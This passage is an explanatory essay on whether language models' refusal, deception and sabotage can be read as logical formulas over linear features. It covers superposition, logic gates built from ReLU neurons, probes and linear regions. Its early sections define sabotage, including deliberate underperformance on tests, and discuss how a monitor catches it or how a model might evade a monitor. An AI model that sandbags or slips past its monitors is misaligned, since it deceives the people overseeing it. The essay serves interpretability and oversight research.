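# How Much of a Neural Network's Safety-Relevant Computation Is Boolean Composition of Linear Features?

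## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure. No programmer writes the rules that the trained network follows, so the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out afterwards. One idea of what those rules might look like dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the artificial neuron. They described the nerve cell as a logical device that fires if the number of its excitatory inputs that have just fired reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input has fired, and otherwise stays silent. Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, shows that a cell with two inputs and a threshold of two computes AND, the same cell with a threshold of one computes OR, and a constantly driven cell with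 one inhibitory input computes NOT.

A modern version of the idea applies logic to meaningful properties instead of single cells. On this view, a language model represents properties such as "this request is harmful" as directions in its internal activity, and combines them with AND, OR and NOT to produce its decisions. For example, it might refuse when a request is harmful AND asks for instructions AND is NOT about fiction.

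The safety-relevant behaviours considered here are refusal, deception and sabotage. Refusal means declining a request because of the harm it could do. Deception means giving an answer or an account that conflicts with the model's own information, in a way that misleads the reader, so an honest mistake does not count. Sabotage means doing an assigned task badly or harmfully while appearing to cooperate, including underperforming on a test on purpose. A short logical rule for any of these would be valuable, because a person could read it and notice a clause such as "nobody is checking". No study has directly measured how much of the computation behind these behaviours such rules capture. The existing evidence bears on parts of the claim, and one part can be true while another is false.

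### Activations, layers and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, typically several thousand) for each token. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, unlike its weights, which are the same for every input. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) uses a common comparison of the residual stream to a communication channel, in which later layers read what earlier layers have written.

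An attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how strongly to weight the earlier ones and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It takes many weighted sums of the incoming vector, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results to the residual stream. Each nonlinear unit is a neuron. The simplest such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent language models use smoother variants, but ReLU keeps the arithmetic exact. In a toy example from Işık's (2026) Stanford slides, one neuron responds to "Michael", another to "Jordan" and a third to "Michael Jordan", and the layer then adds "plays basketball" to the token's vector.

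A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. Wattenberg and Viégas write the vector for a token as a weighted sum,

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where each v is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and each a is that feature's strength on the present input, "or sometimes just presence or absence". A good deal of what follows turns on that "sometimes". The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions, in which case the directions have to overlap and reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. This is superposition, and it works tolerably as long as few features are active at once.

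### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit its present popularity to the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. They count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition of "linear" had conflated two ideas: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine linearly. Olah considers the second more important. It means that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors, and a more intense feature by a longer vector. A feature that is linear in this sense therefore has a strength, which a Boolean gate does not use because its inputs are only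 true or false.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two forms of the feature hypothesis, and most later discussion uses this distinction. The weak form says that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form says that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence that a network uses nothing else. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

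Smith borrows part of the case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may move its knights correctly by looking up an explicit rule, or it may use circuits and heuristics that don't contain the rule, in which case its knowledge is tacit. Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit, because otherwise every explicit rule would need another explicit rule for applying it. If a model's disposition to deceive were tacit, there might be no "deceive now" feature to find.

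The logical picture requires something like the strong form restricted to one behaviour, namely that all the features on which refusal (or deception, or sabotage) depends are directions. The weak form is not enough, because it would hold even if sentiment were a direction and no feature relevant to sabotage were. The unrestricted strong form also covers features such as verb endings, which don't matter when checking a model for deception.

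Lee and colleagues also argue that no observation can refute the weak form, because defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose specifying the model, layer, feature and data before making the claim. The choice of feature can matter a great deal. They cite a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers separated white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but separated "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy. The same caution applies to "harmful", because a model may well classify harm differently from the people labelling the test set.

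### Four parts that can fail separately

The full claim is that the inputs to a decision are linearly readable, that their on/off values suffice, that they are combined by a short logical formula, and that the network causally uses this formula.

A feature is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the activations, followed by a threshold, recovers it. A network can store a feature as a direction without making it linearly readable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the hypothesis into linear representation (the network embeds features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear decoder can recover them). Even a readable feature may not be usable by the next layer. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, note that a plane may separate the "on" cases from the "off" cases by an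 arbitrarily thin margin, and prove that an MLP layer may then be unable to produce even the AND of two such features in linearly separable form. Their stricter definition requires a weighted sum that is within a small error ε of 1 whenever the feature is on and within ε of 0 whenever it is off. The next layer can combine features that meet this standard, but a classifier's good accuracy on a test set is far from enough to show that they meet it.

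On/off values suffice if replacing each feature's strength with 0 or 1 leaves the model's decision unchanged. This test can fail even if every feature is perfectly readable. For example, a model might refuse only when a request's harmfulness exceeds a threshold that depends on how plausible the user's stated purpose is.

The third part, a short formula, concerns how the network combines the inputs to reach the decision. A network could use twenty on/off features and still combine them in a way that no short formula in AND, OR and NOT reproduces.

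Observation alone cannot show that a feature is causally used. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, when a feature becomes linearly decodable at some layer, from its use, when later computation depends on it. A probe (a small classifier trained to read a named property from activations) can only show formation. To show use, an experimenter has to change the feature inside the network and observe the corresponding change in output. The same is true of formulas. "Harmful AND asks for instructions" could predict every refusal in a dataset while the network in fact responds to a handful of alarming words that happen to occur in the same requests. Dehghani makes the point about McCulloch and Pitts's own nets that the analyst assigns the proposition attached to a unit, and that many different nets can realise the same proposition.

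*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level requires only that some decoder does better than chance, and the highest requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence for a complete account of a behaviour as Boolean composition of linear features would have to reach the highest level.

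### One neuron as a logic gate

ReLU networks can compute Boolean logic exactly when their inputs are bits. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a single neuron computes AND as ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) builds NOT as ReLU(1 − a) and OR as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)), then combines such gates into networks that run any Turing machine for a bounded number of steps without training.

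XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, takes slightly more. Dehghani gives the standard proof that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Suppose the unit fires when w₁a + w₂b ≥ θ. Firing on (1,0) and on (0,1) requires w₁ ≥ θ and w₂ ≥ θ, and silence on (0,0) requires θ > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires on (1,1), where it should be silent. Adding one neuron repairs this:

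XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

The formula takes very little extra computation in a transformer, because the residual stream already carries a and b past the MLP layer and the layer only has to add the correction.

Away from the corners both formulas still return numbers, but the numbers stop being truth values.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
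| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, rounding the inputs first gives 1 AND 1, which is 1, but rounding the neuron's output of 0.3 gives 0. The logical description of this neuron therefore depends on where the analyst rounds, and the network does not round anywhere. The last row may show a worse problem. A feature's strength can exceed 1, and a feature of strength 2 drives the "AND" neuron to full output even when the other feature is absent. If a were "harmful" and b were "asks for instructions", an extremely harmful statement that asked for nothing would register as both.

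Real networks may still compute logic, but we can't tell from the weights alone. We also need to know what values the inputs take. A neuron whose inputs cluster near 0 and 1 is a logic gate for practical purposes, but an identical neuron with spread-out inputs is doing arithmetic.

### Why the formula has to be short

The claim that a decision is a logical formula of its features is trivially true unless the formula's size is limited, because any function of finitely many bits has such a formula. One can be built by writing each combination of inputs that gives a "yes" as an AND of features and negated features, then joining these terms with OR. The result is called disjunctive normal form. Dehghani notes that this construction proves the function can be realised, but not that it can be realised efficiently, since the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Bates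 uses the same construction to build a ReLU network with one hidden neuron per term.

Every language model is trivially a Boolean circuit, because it runs on digital hardware that stores activations as bits and computes them with logic gates. This doesn't explain why a model refused a request. The claim has content only if the inputs are properties that people can understand and the formula is much shorter than a list of cases.

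Whether a formula is short depends on whether one measures its size or its depth. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions for circuits of logic gates. Size is the number of gates, and depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Reducing depth can greatly increase size. For example, computing parity means determining whether an odd number of inputs is on. For 30 inputs, an OR of ANDs needs 2²⁹ terms, about 537 million. A chain of 29 XORs needs only 116 gates, at four gates per XOR, but it is deeper. A classic result says that circuits of AND, OR and NOT with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates cannot compute parity as the number of inputs grows, whereas circuits of threshold gates can. Depth also constrains a model, because it has a fixed number of layers in which to process each token. There is no agreed cut-off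 for "short", but a formula that keeps growing as the analyst adds test cases is memorising them.

### What the network could be doing instead

Parity is an artificial task. A more plausible alternative to short formulas is weighted voting, in which many features each contribute a little to the decision and the total has to pass a threshold. AND and OR are special cases, in which the threshold is all of the features or just one. Thresholds in between can require much longer formulas. A single neuron with eleven equal weights can compute "at least six of these eleven warning signs are present", but an OR of ANDs needs 462 terms, one for each way of choosing six signs. With 21 signs and a threshold of eleven, it needs 352,716. A model that refused by majority vote would still be easy enough to understand, but the natural description would be a list of weights rather than a logical formula.

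The network may also use graded quantities, such as how dangerous a request is or how confident the model is in an answer. An analyst can approximate a graded quantity with many on/off features ("danger above 0.1", "danger above 0.2" and so on). Adding more of these features makes the approximation more accurate but the formula longer.

Some features need several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al.) found circular representations that models use in modular arithmetic, where moving the activations around the circle changes the answer predictably. Relations between things pose a similar problem. Wattenberg and Viégas observe that the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. Likewise, on/off features for "user", "assistant" and "deceives" alone cannot distinguish an assistant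 deceiving a user from a user deceiving the assistant. The network would need either a separate feature for each arrangement or some way to bind the parts together.

### What "how much" can mean

If someone proposes a description of a behaviour in terms of linear features and logic, there are at least four ways to measure how much of the behaviour it captures, and the results may not agree even roughly.

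One measure is the share of activation variance explained, usually written R², which is one minus the description's mean squared error divided by the variance of its target. Shi and colleagues give a small example of how much R² can understate what a linear description captures. Two independent features are each on with probability p, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear reconstruction of f₁ from h has an R² of exactly one half, however small p is. Yet a rule that counts f₁ as on whenever h is above 0.5 is wrong only when both features are on. For p = 0.01, it catches 99% of the cases where f₁ is on and raises no false alarms.

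Variance is also a poor measure of whether a network is performing logic. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with logic units built into its MLP layers, each computing an AND or AND-NOT of two inputs. In the eight layers listed, these units supplied between 30% and 47% of what the MLP layer wrote to the residual stream, but only the first layer showed informative structure in both inputs. The logic units in the later layers therefore appear to perform little two-input logic, even though their share of the output is comparable to that in the first layer.

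Another measure is the share of task loss recovered. A language model's loss is its average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. The experimenter replaces the network's activations with the description's reconstruction of them and measures the loss, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them alone scores 100%. If the loss is 10 with the activations deleted, 3 with the model intact and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the score is 95%. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq objects that this scale makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because loss gets harder to improve as it falls, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. A description that captured only 50% of a model's features, or even 10%, might change the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Variance and loss are also both averages over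 ordinary text, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens barely affects either. Olah suspects that the vast majority of features may be extremely rare. A feature connected with sabotage could easily be among them.

Another measure is the share of requests on which the formula makes the same decision as the model. This is closer to what matters for safety, but it depends heavily on the mix of requests. If the model refuses one request in a thousand, the formula "never refuse" agrees with it 99.9% of the time. A fair test needs plenty of requests that the model refuses and plenty that it answers, including harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them.

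Deception and sabotage often take many steps, so the natural unit for studying them is the episode, meaning a whole conversation or task. If a formula predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step of a 100-step episode right only 37% of the time. A monitor, however, needs only one alarm to detect sabotage in an episode. If it recognised the sabotage in 5% of the steps, again independently, it would raise at least one alarm in more than 99% of such episodes. Real errors are rarely independent, and a model that evades the monitor at one step may evade it at all of them for the same reason.

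## Theory: how a layer can compute logical functions of many features

A neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features as ReLU(a + b − 1), but a layer with one neuron for each pair of features would quickly become too large to build. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. If each logic gate needed its own neuron, a language model could compute only a small fraction of the possible Boolean functions of its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that a layer might compute more functions by sharing neurons between them, just as it can store more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this computation in superposition. In one small experiment, a network learned to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained network had fewer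 neurons than inputs and used each neuron for several inputs.

### Every pairwise AND from shared neurons

Hänni and colleagues worked out how such sharing could produce logic. They consider m features that are each 0 or 1, with at most s of them on for any one input, and look for a layer from which a weighted sum can read the AND of any pair. Their layer has d neurons. Each neuron has its own random subset of the features, counts how many of them are on, and subtracts 1. (The −1 is the neuron's bias, a constant added to its weighted sum.) Its output is therefore

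ReLU(number of its features that are on − 1),

which is 0 when none or one of them is on, 1 when two are on and 2 when three are on. To read "feature 1 AND feature 2", one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose that only two neurons do, and that their subsets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}.

| Features on | Neuron {1, 2, 3} | Neuron {1, 2, 5} | Average | Correct value of 1 AND 2 |
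|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

When features 1 and 2 are on, both neurons output 1, so the average is 1, which is correct. When features 1 and 3 are on, the first neuron also outputs 1, because it responds to any two of its features, and the average is 0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and averaging over more neurons reduces it. If 100 neurons contained both 1 and 2, and only three of those also contained 3, the average with features 1 and 3 on would be 0.03. Interference can only raise the average, since extra features only add to a neuron's count.

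The subsets can be neither too large nor too small. Let p be the probability that a neuron's subset includes any given feature. About p²d neurons then include a particular pair, and a fraction p of those also include a particular third feature. A small p keeps the interference low, but if p is too small, some pairs will have no neuron. Hänni and colleagues choose p = (log m)²/√d. Each pair then has about (log m)⁴ neurons, and their bound on the interference shrinks as 1/√d when the layer gets wider. The bound also grows as s², so the method depends on few features being on at once.

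For a fixed s and a large m, they prove that about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons bring every reading within ε of the right answer on every permitted input. This is far fewer than one neuron per pair, but only when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion, a twentieth of the number of pairs. An error of ε = 0.1 multiplies that by 100, to about five times the number of pairs. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows with m, but it doesn't give a usable size for a real layer. Trained toy networks need far fewer neurons, though without a guarantee that covers every input.

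These figures also assume that each feature has its own input line. In a language model, features reach the MLP layer already in superposition, so a neuron that reads one subset of features also picks up a little of the others. The published widths for this case conflict. The abstract and opening figure of Hänni and colleagues' paper give a width that grows as m^(2/3), while Shi and colleagues' survey gives √m/ε². The survey is right about a single layer, since its figure matches the theorem in Hänni and colleagues' paper, again ignoring powers of log m. The 2/3 exponent matches a different theorem in that paper, about deep circuits. For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000.

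### From pairs to whole formulas

Once ANDs are readable, adding and subtracting them gives other logical functions. For example, "a OR b" is a + b minus "a AND b". The rule "harmful AND asks for instructions AND NOT fiction" is "harmful AND asks for instructions" minus "harmful AND asks for instructions AND fiction". Extending AND to n features only requires changing the bias from −1 to −(n − 1). In this way, Hänni and colleagues show that a single layer can make the outputs of any sparse Boolean circuit linearly readable, although the layer's width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

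Deeper formulas are therefore better spread over several layers, but small errors in one layer's readings then feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each layer of logic. The error-correcting layer applies a staircase-shaped function, built from ReLUs, that rounds any value within a third of a whole number to that number, so 0.9 and 1.2 both become 1. With these layers, a network of width d can run a circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material.

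A group of ReLUs can round its inputs, though a single ReLU doesn't. A language model that performed long chains of logic would probably need this or some similar form of error correction. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changes to the activations hardly alter the output until they exceed a certain size, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence of error correction.

### Storing, reading and computing

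A layer needs very different widths to store features, to make them linearly readable, and to compute new ones.

A layer can store m features, of which at most s are on at once, in a width proportional to s·log(m/s) if the decoder may be nonlinear. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. But a neuron starts with a weighted sum, so the next layer can directly use only what a weighted sum can read. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to s²·log m is enough to make the features readable this way, and that a width proportional to (s²/log s)·log(m/s) is necessary.

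With a linear decoder, the required dimension d grows with s² because interference from the other active features adds up. In the worst case their contributions all have the same sign, so each has to be smaller than ε/s. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d must be about s²/ε², times a logarithm. For a million features, with all constants set to 1, ten active features need about 115 dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and 1,400 with a linear one. A hundred active features need about 920 with a nonlinear decoder and 138,000 with a linear one.

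Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound also holds when features are either on or off and a reading only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. A layer could therefore hold many features that the next layer cannot pick out in one step and that a linear probe would miss. But the bound covers reading all m features in every permitted combination, so a network could still keep a few important ones easy to read. Garg and colleagues also show that the direction that reads a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the direction that writes it. In tests of causal use, pushing the activations along a probe's direction may therefore not be the same as adding the feature.

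Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies layers that compute m′ new features, such as a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. It derives a lower bound by counting the lists a network might have to compute. With a fixed architecture, the weights alone determine which list the network computes. The same m′ outputs can appear in m′! different orders, so the weights need at least log₂(m′!) bits to cover every order, which is roughly m′·log m′. For a million outputs, that is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if the bits per weight and the depth are fixed, n must grow at least as fast as √(m′·log m′). A single layer with one bit per weight needs at least about 4,300 neurons to compute a million outputs. Storing a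 million features when few are active takes a width proportional to log m′, which is about 20 before constants.

Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make some errors, and they build a network whose width, proportional to √m′·log m′, is close to the bound. The bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

The all-pairs construction makes all m²/2 or so ANDs readable with a width of about √m. This doesn't break the limit because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the tasks differ. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so the layer's weights don't have to encode which ANDs to compute. The selection happens in the readout instead, so a later layer that needs particular ANDs has to use its own weights to select them.

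Adler and Shavit's network computes its outputs exactly, so chained copies of it don't accumulate error. This gives it a capacity of nearly d² features per layer, compared with d^1.5 for Hänni and colleagues' deep circuits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage, but Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness alone explains the gap. Both constructions need sparse features. Adler and Shavit's network grows by a factor of s·2^s·log m when s features can be active at once, and the s·2^s part rises from 8 for two active features to about 21 million for twenty.

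### Readable ANDs in untrained layers

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. The required width again grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. A simplified version, with weights of +1 or −1 and no bias, shows why. Its neurons fall into four types, according to the signs of their weights on features 1 and 2.

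| Weights on features 1 and 2 | Output with only 1 on | Output with only 2 on | Output with both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracting the outputs of the others, and halving the result gives 0 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are, which is exactly AND. In a real random layer, the weights vary in size and other active features add noise, but averaging over the many neurons of each type removes most of the noise.

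This means that a probe's success can be little evidence that training taught a layer to compute a combination of features. Suppose that a probe on the layer's output detects "harmful AND asks for instructions" very accurately. If both features were readable in the layer's input, their AND could well have been readable in its output even if the layer had never been trained. Hänni and colleagues add that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses it, and they suggest that their result could account for the arbitrary XORs that probes have found in language models.

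The theorem doesn't undermine probes for the separate features, because it assumes the input already contains them. Its readout also requires knowing the layer's weights, and Shi and colleagues caution that a probe trained on limited data isn't guaranteed to find the same combination. An experimenter can still train the same probe on a copy of the layer with randomised weights. If the probe scores as well on the copy, the original score isn't evidence of what the layer learned.

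The same fact makes logical functions easier for a model to learn. If the ANDs are present from the start, training only has to find useful ways to read them.

### What training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the all-pairs task to see whether they would learn the sparse random subsets used in the theory. The standard set-up had 100 on/off features, with three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each feature had its own input, and a trained linear readout produced the ANDs. Since almost all pairs are off on any given input, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally.

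The networks learned to compute the ANDs, but with a different circuit. Each neuron read every feature, with a weight that took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. The readout for a pair was similar to the one for random layers. It added the outputs of neurons whose two weights had the same sign and subtracted the others. With a bias of 0.05, a neuron with two positive weights outputs 0.25 when both features are on, while the other types output 0, so multiplying by 4 gives 1. When only one feature is on, a neuron with two positive weights outputs 0.15, and so does a neuron with a positive weight for that feature and a negative weight for the other. The readout adds the first and subtracts the second, so they cancel.

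Newgas estimates that this dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse one when few features are on, because each reading averages over more neurons. The estimate relies on approximations and is not rigorously proved. Training with the first layer frozen at random values led to a similar pattern of readouts, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor, which means that much of the logic came from the readout.

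The solution began to break down at about ten active features, especially in narrow layers. Some networks then output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two features, giving 0.4 with one on and 0.8 with both on. A later threshold could still turn this graded output into an AND.

In the dense circuit, every neuron computes a little of each AND, so no single neuron acts as the gate for a particular one, even though the function has a very short logical description. Other tasks seem to produce tidier circuits. In their construction, Adler and Shavit route inputs that affect few outputs to small groups of neurons reserved for those outputs, and they report that later work found the same routing in small networks trained on chosen lists of ANDs.

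### The dispute over compressed computation

A separate line of experiments used a simpler function than AND. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. A fixed random matrix spread the inputs over a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which also carried them past the neurons to the output. If inputs don't share neurons, the best simple solution is to give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this, as if 50 neurons were computing 100 functions. Braun and colleagues already suspected that this might not be computation in superposition, so they called it "compressed computation".

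Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to unintended leakage between features. The random directions were not exactly perpendicular, so each input slightly affected the outputs of the others. The neurons' real target was therefore ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M cancels the leakage. Ignoring a feature gives an average loss of 1/6 when it is active, so ignoring half of them gives a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat this loss for sparse inputs. A network trained with the leakage returned to 0.0833 as soon as they fine-tuned it on clean targets. When they used random matrices for M instead, the loss fell as the entries grew, up to a scale of about 0.03. The network's advantage came from the linear correction, not from computing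 100 nonlinear functions, although they could not fully explain how the correction helped.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, which also removed the leakage. When trained on the usual squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. To see why the exponent matters, suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and ignore another, with errors of 0 and 1, or compute both imperfectly, with errors of 0.8 each. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring one feature is better. With fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.82, so computing both is better. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5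 to 8, led the network to spread the error across features.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 features. To test this, they moved the neuron values that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they could match. Given the list of each feature's neurons, three numbers are enough to build a network with 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half the features.

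Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so their disagreements are mostly corrections within one line of work. The latest result is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a small network with a suitable loss. It is weaker evidence for Boolean composition. The neuron sets resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match "suggestive rather than exact", because their network computes graded values and not ANDs. Its features are linear and share neurons, but replacing the inputs with 0 or 1 would destroy the quantity it computes.

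### The distance to language models

In theory, a layer can compute a great deal of logic over linear features despite superposition, which answers one objection to the logical picture. The resources required grow slowly when few features are on at once. No theorem implies that a trained language model computes this way. The constructions assume on/off features and sparse inputs, which are part of what must be shown for the logical picture to hold. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that real networks also use graded features, and they regard it as open whether even a significant fraction of features is sparse. They also say their whole way of looking at the computation could turn out to be "thoroughly confused".

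The trained networks are also much smaller than language models, with one or two layers and mostly about 100 features. They were trained on squared or fourth-power error, so these experiments don't show which kind of solution a language model's next-token loss favours.

Even a direct test on a language model would depend on choosing the right measure. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that a layer can get all but a tiny fraction of its gates right on average, with an expected error below 10⁻²¹, and still make a mistake on most inputs because it has so many gates. With a million features there are 500 billion pairwise ANDs, so a layer that gets only one in 100 billion wrong still makes five mistakes per input on average. According to the same paper, a layer with far fewer dimensions than features is compatible with several mechanisms, so counting dimensions cannot identify which one a model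 uses.

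## Linear regions: an exact logical description and its size

Hänni and colleagues' constructions show that a network could compute logic over its features. Every ReLU network also has an exact logical description, whatever it has learned. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero (off) or passes on its weighted sum unchanged (on). For inputs that turn on the same neurons, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a single linear function of the input, plus a constant. The network is therefore equivalent to a list of rules of the form "IF these neurons are on and the others are off, THEN apply this linear function".

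### The list for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Neuron i outputs ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the input vector, wᵢ holds the neuron's weights and bᵢ is its bias. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a vector vᵢ and adds the results. Now pick any set S of neurons. The inputs that turn on exactly these neurons are the ones for which

wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0 for every i in S, and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every i not in S.

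These inputs form a linear region. The neurons outside S output zero, so everywhere in the region the network computes

f(x) = Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with the sum running over the neurons in S.

The IF part of each case is an AND of n inequalities, and the THEN part is a linear function. For example, the XOR formula a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) has one neuron and therefore two cases. If a + b ≤ 1, the output is a + b, and otherwise it is 2 − a − b.

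A network with two inputs and three neurons has at most seven linear regions. For example, such a network could compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

| Neurons on | Condition on the inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₁ |
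| 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₂ |
| 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| none | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | impossible |

Three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns, but no input produces the last one, because two numbers that are at most zero can't add up to one. No other choice of weights produces all eight either, because each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. The first line cuts the plane in two, and the second can make four parts. The third line can cross the other two at only two points, so it passes through at most three of the four parts and splits each in two, which makes at most seven.

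Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove one layer at a time that deeper networks have the same kind of list. Inside a region of the first layer, that layer's outputs are linear in x, so the on/off conditions for the second layer are also linear inequalities in x. The same argument applies to each later layer. Setting the weights of the neurons that are off to zero and multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives the linear function for a region.

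If the output is a yes/no decision, such as refusing when f(x) > 0, each case needs one more inequality. The decision is then an OR of ANDs, as in disjunctive normal form, but with linear inequalities in place of the logical picture's meaningful features. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure in classifiers, where the inputs assigned to one class form a union of flat-sided shapes.

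### How quickly the list grows

A layer with n neurons and d inputs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

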